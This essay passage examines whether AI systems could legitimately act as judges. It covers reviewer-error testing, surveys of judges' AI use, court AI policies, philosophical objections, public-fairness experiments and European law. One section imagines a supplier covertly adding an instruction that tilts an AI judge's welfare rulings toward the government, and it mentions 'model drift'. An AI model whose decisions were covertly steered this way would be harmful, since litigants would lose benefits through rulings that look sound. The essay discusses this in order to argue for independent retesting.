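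A court could test how much time reviewers need by planting known errors in 200 drafts, randomly giving reviewers 10, 30, 60 or 120 minutes, and comparing how many errors each group finds. It could also track how often reviewers change a draft. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with COMPAS in about 10% of cases. If a silent trial showed that an AI judge errs in 4% of cases, and reviewers change only 0.5% of its drafts, they are missing at least seven of every eight errors.

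### How many federal judges use AI

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey sent to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active US federal judges in the courts it covered, of whom 112 replied. Just over 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22% did so weekly or daily. The most common use was legal research, which 30% reported. Respondents preferred tools built for lawyers to general ones such as ChatGPT.

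With 112 replies, the 60% figure has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The judges who did not answer add more uncertainty, because the true figure for the sample could be anywhere from about 14%, if none of them use AI, to about 91%, if all of them do. Neither extreme is likely, but judges who draft with AI may have been less willing to answer, and so may those with no interest in it. Only six appeal judges replied, too few to draw conclusions about appeal courts.

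Judges' answers about rules in their own offices are more worrying. One judge in three permits staff to use AI, 20% formally forbid it, 18% discourage it without forbidding it, and 24% have no official policy. Nearly half said their court's administrators had not provided any training. Judges also answered for their staff, and may not always know what staff do. Neals, for example, had forbidden AI in research and drafting, but his intern used it anyway.

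The federal courts' administrative office issued interim guidance on AI in July 2025 but declined to share it with Bloomberg Government. The office told Senator Grassley that judges are accountable for all the work they do with AI, although litigants cannot read the guidance those judges are supposed to follow.

### What the official rules require

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules. It treats an AI system as high-risk if a court uses it to research or interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a particular case, and it covers similar uses in arbitration. Purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments, are not included. According to a recital, which guides interpretation, final decision-making must remain "a human-driven activity". Suppliers must keep logs, document how high-risk systems perform and design them so that people can oversee them.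 Overseers must be able to guard against automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's output. Courts that use a high-risk system to help decide cases about individuals must tell those individuals.

That last duty would give litigants in Europe something that the courts in Los Angeles and Riverside have not promised. They will have to wait for it because the EU has postponed the main duties for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

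The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary of England and Wales published its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* on 9 October 2026, promising that AI will "support but not replace judicial decision-making". According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, AI may not determine the outcome of a case or displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. A steering group must assess new tools before courts use them. According to Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, the responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output and "remains fully accountable". The judiciary's pilots have rightly examined how much human checking different tools need. Until there is a figure, "reviewed, verified and approved" could mean that a judge spent six minutes on the draft or two hours on the file.

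A ban on AI decisions is also harder to apply than it sounds. The Ministry of Justice plans to test AI assistants that analyse case material for Crown Court judges, and Scottish Legal News reports that the ministry says they will play no role in decisions. But a judge who reads a summary instead of the file bases the decision on what the summary includes. If it leaves out the alibi witness, the AI has affected the verdict even though the judge made the decision.

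Other courts have set similar limits. When New York's Unified Court System (2025) announced its AI policy, its chief administrative judge stressed that AI is not meant to replace human judgement or decision-making. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI* recommends that the Australian state prohibit AI for judicial decisions but not for supporting work. UNESCO's *Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* (2025) set out 15 principles, including human oversight, auditability and the ability to contest a decision. The UNESCO guidelines are advisory, so litigants cannot enforce them.

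In India, the High Court of Kerala adopted a policy on AI for the state's district courts in July 2025. Judges and staff may not use AI to reach any finding, order or judgment, and may use only approved tools for other work. Breaking the rules can lead to disciplinary action. Courts must also record each use of AI, including the tool and how a person checked its output. This record would help a litigant more than another statement that humans remain in charge, because an appeal court could see whether anyone had checked a detail such as the date of an email.

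## Whether a well-tested AI judge would have the authority to rule

Suppose an AI judge has passed every test a court can devise, and anyone can have its rulings checked. It orders the owner of the bathroom to pay £2,300, which is the correct sum. The owner can still ask what gives the AI judge the right to decide.

### Trustworthiness, trust and legitimacy

A judge is trusted if people rely on the judge's rulings, and trustworthy if the rulings deserve that reliance. A judge is legitimate if the judge has the right to bind the losing party, even when that party thinks the ruling is wrong.

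If a very able, trustworthy retired judge living next door heard both sides and wrote a careful letter ordering the owner to pay £2,300, the owner could ignore it, because nobody gave the neighbour the right to decide. That would be true even if the whole street trusted her. The owner has to pay what the county court judge orders, even if he is less able than the neighbour. A popular fraud who settles quarrels for bribes is trusted without deserving it, and has no right to bind anyone either.

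A court can also keep its authority when most people disapprove of it. The US Supreme Court's rulings still bound all Americans when a September Gallup poll found that 61% disapproved of how it was doing its job and 34% approved (Lotz, 2026, *Americans' thumbs-down verdict on SCOTUS*).

Parliament could give an AI judge legal authority by statute. The harder question is whether that would be wrong even if the AI ruled well. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) distinguishes the legitimacy of an outcome from the legitimacy of the procedure and of the structure behind it, which includes who sets the system's objectives. Most tests of AI judges examine outcomes, so they do little to answer objections about procedure and structure.

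### Judges who could stand in the dock

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that judges should be people who could themselves stand trial, a condition they call role-reversibility. On their view, judgment is a form of self-rule only if whoever passes it could one day be judged. An AI has no liberty or money to lose and cannot be a defendant. They think the legal system will be ready for AI judges when it also has AI defendants. Until then, they argue, a democracy should keep some kinds of judging for humans, even if machines become better at it in every practical respect. Their main example is the criminal jury, whose members know that a jury could try them too.

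Many human judges don't meet the standard set by the premise about self-rule. American immigration judges are citizens, so none of them could need asylum in the United States. People complain that asylum rulings depend too much on which judge hears the case, but they seldom argue that a citizen has no right to make those rulings. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could answer that the ideal still matters where courts only partly meet it.

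An AI cannot be a defendant, but the legislators who wrote the law, the officials who chose the system and the voters who elected them would also be exercising power, and any of them could appear before the AI as a defendant.

In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) gives the best reply, arguing that role-reversibility serves further ends that AI judges might achieve in another way. For example, a judge who could be the next defendant has a reason not to be cruel, and a court could instead test an AI for cruelty. This reply works if role-reversibility is only a means, but not if a convicted person is entitled to hear the verdict from an equal, because no test result can make an AI an equal.

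In a follow-up, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) add that role-reversibility makes mercy easier and that mercy is impossible to automate, even in principle. A state could respond by letting an AI set the sentence and a human reduce it, but that would preserve mercy only if the human had time to consider each prisoner.

### A hearing before someone who understands

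Lon Fuller, who invented the case of the trapped cavers, thought adjudication was distinctive because the parties take part in it by presenting evidence and reasoned arguments. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that a legal system respects people by treating them as having their own view of how a rule applies to them. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) discusses how these ideas count against AI judges. The argument is that a court owes the parties real consideration of what they say, and a machine cannot give it because it does not understand anything.

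To say that an AI judge "understands" a party might mean that its ruling responds, for good reasons, to what the party said. A paired-case test can check this by removing the owner's best point from one version of the case. Chen and colleagues cite reading-comprehension programs whose accuracy fell from over 75% to 7% when researchers added ungrammatical distractions to the text. Those programs date from 2017, so they are poor evidence about current models.

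Understanding might instead mean knowing from experience what a party is going through. If every hearing required that, many decisions that humans make from written submissions alone would also fail to meet the requirement.

The premise about real consideration is the strongest part of the argument. Linna and Linna point out that calculating how much time each side had to speak isn't enough. A system could let the owner type for an hour and ignore every word. But sometimes the alternative to an AI hearing is no real hearing. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that government agencies could use AI to replace standard refusal letters with individual explanations, which would cost much less than having people write them.

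Solovey, Flanagan and Chen, in *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, held focus groups with 12 British judges, including five from the UK Supreme Court. One described the "catharsis" of a trial, which lets losers feel that they had a fair hearing and can move on. Another imagined society insisting that a human decide whether to take children from their families, even if an AI would decide better. Judges have an obvious interest in believing that people need human judges, and only one of the 12 sat in a county court, which is where the bathroom dispute would be heard. But their argument is a good one in cases that centre on people's own accounts of their lives, such as custody and sentencing. For unpaid invoices, a court could meet most of the objection by offering a human hearing to any party who asks for one.

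### Whether the law would freeze

Case law develops partly because judges disagree. Two courts read a rule differently, each gives reasons, and a higher court chooses between them. If every lower court used the same model, and that model had learned from past decisions, the courts would stop disagreeing and the law would stay roughly where it was when the developer trained the model.

In the bathroom dispute, nobody knows how costly the defects must be before the builder gets nothing. Human judges might set the threshold at 10%, 20% or 30% of the price, and an appeal court would eventually have to compare their reasons. A single model might set it at 20% every time. Builders and owners would learn this and settle accordingly, so 20% would become the law in practice without any court having defended it.

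The claim that an AI can only repeat old law is too strong. Hart, who wrote about a rule banning vehicles from a park, warned against giving a rule's words the same meaning in every case. That is a fair description of how older programs applied rules, by following a fixed decision tree. *The Rule of Law or the Rule of Robots?* describes experiments in which language models, like people, sometimes put a law's purpose above its wording, with no precedent to guide them. But Posner and Saran found that GPT-4o followed precedent more closely than judges did. Models can evidently depart from a law's wording, though this is a smaller step than starting a new line of law, as the majority did in *Riggs v. Palmer*.

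A court could use several models to bring back some variety, but they may share tendencies and errors, and random differences between them can't replace reasoned ones. A better answer is to let AI decide small claims, most of which never change the law, and keep humans in the appeal courts. One of the British judges said "we can't have a room of robots doing that" about the discussions between colleagues before and after a hearing.

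This would work as long as enough disputes reached human judges. Appeals alone may not be enough, because few people will spend thousands of pounds to appeal a ruling about a £3,000 bathroom. The court could also send a random sample of close cases to human judges, who would write full opinions for the AI to follow.

### One supplier for every court

Judicial independence means that nobody, including the government and senior judges, can tell a judge how to decide a case. But whoever trains an AI judge, writes its instructions or updates it can change how it decides. If every court used the same model, one change would affect every court at once, and nobody could detect it from a single ruling. The supplier, or a government that controlled the supplier, would then have a power over the courts that no minister in a country with independent judges has now.

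Suppose an AI decides 100,000 welfare appeals a year, and the government is a party to all of them. Someone adds an instruction to give "due weight" to the department's findings, and this switches the outcome of 3% of the appeals in the department's favor. Three thousand people a year lose benefits, and each receives a ruling that looks sensible.

Such a change can happen without anyone intending it. According to Lat's report of a panel discussion, the former federal judge Katherine Forrest warned of "model drift", in which a model develops in ways its designers would find deeply problematic. She also warned that not all developers are conscientious about building in human values.

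A supplier that disliked an AI judge's rulings could retrain it. Governments already influence courts by appointing judges, but this takes years, and judges can defy the people who appointed them. In 1974, three justices whom President Nixon had appointed joined the unanimous ruling that he must hand over the White House tapes.

A stronger reply is that interference is easier to catch in a single system. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* argues that decisions centralised in one or a few AI systems could be evaluated and corrected more rigorously than those of human staff. If the welfare tribunal retested the model on old appeals after every update, it would see that nearly all the changed results favoured the department.

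This protects litigants only if someone independent of both the government and the supplier runs the test and can refuse the update. It also doesn't address values that the supplier built in from the start. Good test results do less to answer this objection than the other three, because testing how the AI rules now can't show who could change it later.

### Consent and compulsion

If the builder and the owner both agreed to let an AI decide, their agreement gives it the right to rule. That right doesn't depend on good judgment, since people can even agree to settle a dispute by tossing a coin. Arbitration rests on this kind of agreement, and so does the American Arbitration Association's service, in which a human still signs the award. A party who freely chooses an AI arbitrator has little ground to complain that no human heard the case or that the judge can't be put on trial.

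Consent does less to answer the other two objections. If thousands of building disputes moved to private AI arbitration, courts would have fewer cases through which to develop building law. The builder and the owner could also agree to use an AI without knowing that the AI supplier's best customer was a large building firm.

The agreement also has to be real. Someone who buys a camera online may agree to arbitration by accepting terms that almost nobody reads. That buyer has legally consented, but can hardly be said to have chosen the judge.

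A court claims authority even over people who refuse it. If an owner who owed a builder money could decline to be bound by a ruling, the builder would have no way to collect. A compulsory AI judge therefore needs a source of authority other than consent, such as a statute passed after public debate, together with a right to take the case to a human.

As a compromise, a government might let the AI decide unless one side asks for a human judge within 14 days. That is a fair choice if a human hearing costs no more and comes reasonably soon. But a builder who needs the disputed £3,000 to pay suppliers has little choice if the AI can rule tomorrow and a human hearing is a year away.

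### Civil claims and criminal punishment

One of the judges in the focus groups could accept a "cheap and cheerful" AI tool for a £500 dispute over a second-hand car, but struggled to see a role for AI in deciding whether to send someone to prison or take their children into care. There are good reasons for the distinction. A court can correct a mistaken ruling about £500 by ordering repayment with interest, but it can't give back three years spent in prison. A criminal sentence also condemns the offender on the community's behalf, and the case for judgment by an equal is strongest there. And because the state is one of the parties in criminal cases, its control over the judge is more dangerous.

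Refusing to let an AI decide also has different effects in civil and criminal cases. In a civil case, one side is already bearing the loss, so a builder who can't get a ruling is £3,000 worse off. In a criminal case, a defendant waiting for a human judge is still presumed innocent, though the wait is bad for victims and for anyone in custody.

The line between civil and criminal cases is only a rough guide, however. A civil court can take children into care or evict a family, while many parking and speeding penalties are minor. It would be better to ask how much a person could lose, whether the harm is reversible, and whether the state is the opponent.

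### What people accept

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* reports two experiments on how fair Americans think an AI judge would be. In September 2020, Chen and colleagues gave each of 1,710 people one of three stories in which John Smith loses. An arbitrator refuses him a refund for a $2,500 camera, a court denies him bail on a drugs charge, or he gets the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The stories also varied in whether the decision-maker was a human or an algorithm, whether there was a hearing, and whether the reasoning was easy or impossible to follow. In the algorithm's hearing, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words and assessed his credibility and emotions.

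On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair than the human's. The gap was 0.35 points for the camera and 0.56 for the manslaughter sentence, but the difference between these two gaps could easily be due to chance. So the public did not clearly share the British judge's view that prison is a special case.

In March 2021, Chen and colleagues repeated the bail story with 5,086 people. The average fairness ratings, calculated from their regression results, were as follows.

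| Who decided on bail | Without a hearing | With a hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Human judge | 4.59 | 4.95 |
| Algorithm | 4.08 | 4.30 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that a hearing reduces the gap, but it does so only if the algorithm offers one and the human doesn't. The gap then falls from about 0.5 points to 0.3. If both offer a hearing, the gap is almost two-thirds of a point, slightly wider than if neither does, although this increase was not statistically significant. The first experiment showed the same pattern. Combining the two experiments, with more weight on the larger, suggests that a hearing adds about 0.17 points less before an algorithm than before a human, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. An algorithm that gave both a hearing and a clear decision scored about as well as a human who gave neither.

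Chen and colleagues also estimated what explained the gap. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29% of it, beliefs about thoroughness for 27%, beliefs about whether the decision-maker understood John for 12%, and beliefs about whether John had a voice for only 2%. These shares depend on an untestable assumption, but they suggest that people care less about a sympathetic listener than Fuller's and Waldron's arguments would lead one to expect. Better accuracy might therefore make people more willing to accept an algorithm, but the bail story described both decision-makers as highly accurate and people still rated the algorithm lower. The experiments predate ChatGPT, so opinion may have changed since.

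People seem more willing to accept AI that only assists judges. For *The Rule of Law or the Rule of Robots?*, Daniel Chen and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 2,246 people in Kenya. In one of the survey's four stories, a rule bans motorcycle taxis from shopping malls to protect shoppers, and a man rides one in to stop a violent attack. The court convicts or acquits him, guided by research from either "a legal researcher" or "a special computer program". On a five-point scale, people rated the legitimacy of decisions at 3.49 when a program did the research and 3.51 when a human did. It mattered more whether the court followed the rule's purpose, which people rated at 3.59, or its wording, which they rated at 3.40. The human and program versions differed by only a few words, so some people may not have noticed the program. The result applies to AI clerks, not AI judges. In a survey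 that Solovey and colleagues cite, Portuguese judges welcomed AI clerks but not robot judges.

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of other surveys, reports that in 2018, 56% of Americans thought it unacceptable to use automated risk scores in parole decisions, and 42% thought it acceptable. A 2024 study by Kim and Peng found that people in the United States were generally averse to AI judges, but that racial and ethnic minorities approved of them more than the majority population did. The difference could reflect minorities' confidence in AI or their poor opinion of human judges.

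None of this would prove that an AI judge was legitimate, even if everyone approved, since people can approve of a process because it has misled them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a government could stage long hearings that never change the result, or give soothing but untrue explanations. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* describes research from University College Dublin in which explaining how the AI worked made people trust an unfavourable ruling more and feel less inclined to appeal. That is welcome if the ruling is right, but it can also discourage people from appealing a wrong one.

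Survey respondents also aren't bound by the ruling. A majority's approval doesn't show that the court treated the losing party properly. Most white Americans, for example, once accepted segregated railway carriages. Acceptance still matters in practice, though, because people obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair, as psychologists have found, and they might not comply with an unpopular AI judge's rulings.

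### Whether the law guarantees a human judge

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair and public hearing by "an independent and impartial tribunal established by law" in civil and criminal cases. It does not say that the tribunal must be human, which its drafters had no reason to specify in 1950. The European Court of Human Rights does not appear to have decided whether an AI could be a tribunal, but in *Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson v. Iceland* (2020) it said that a tribunal consists of judges chosen for their technical competence and moral integrity, a standard that is difficult to apply to software.

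An AI's provisional decision might still be compatible with Article 6. The Court has long let administrative bodies decide many civil matters and punish minor offences, as long as the person can then go to a proper court with full power to reconsider the case. In *Mutu and Pechstein v. Switzerland* (2018), the Court also held that people can give up some Article 6 rights by consenting to arbitration, but only if they do so freely and unequivocally. The speed skater Claudia Pechstein had to accept arbitration to compete, so the Court treated it as compulsory and applied Article 6.

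Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, comes closer to a right to a human decision. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based "solely" on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. This right does not apply if the person explicitly consents, if the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and whoever controls the data, or if EU or national law authorises the decision with suitable safeguards. Under the first two exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. A parliament could therefore use the third to create an AI small-claims court, if the law included suitable safeguards.

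Having a judge sign every AI draft may not be enough to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The EU AI Act separately expects humans to make final judicial decisions. In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with looser rules that allow most automated decisions with safeguards, so a litigant in England has less protection.

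Constitutional courts have so far ruled on narrower questions. In 2018 France's Constitutional Council held that officials may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without their control and approval, but this ruling covers administrative decisions, not court judgments. Colombia's Constitutional Court came closer in 2024, when it reviewed a ruling by a Cartagena judge who had put questions to ChatGPT in a case about an autistic child's medical costs. The court found no breach of due process because he had reached his decision before consulting ChatGPT. It also held that AI cannot replace a judge's own reasoning, and told the body that runs Colombia's courts to write guidelines.
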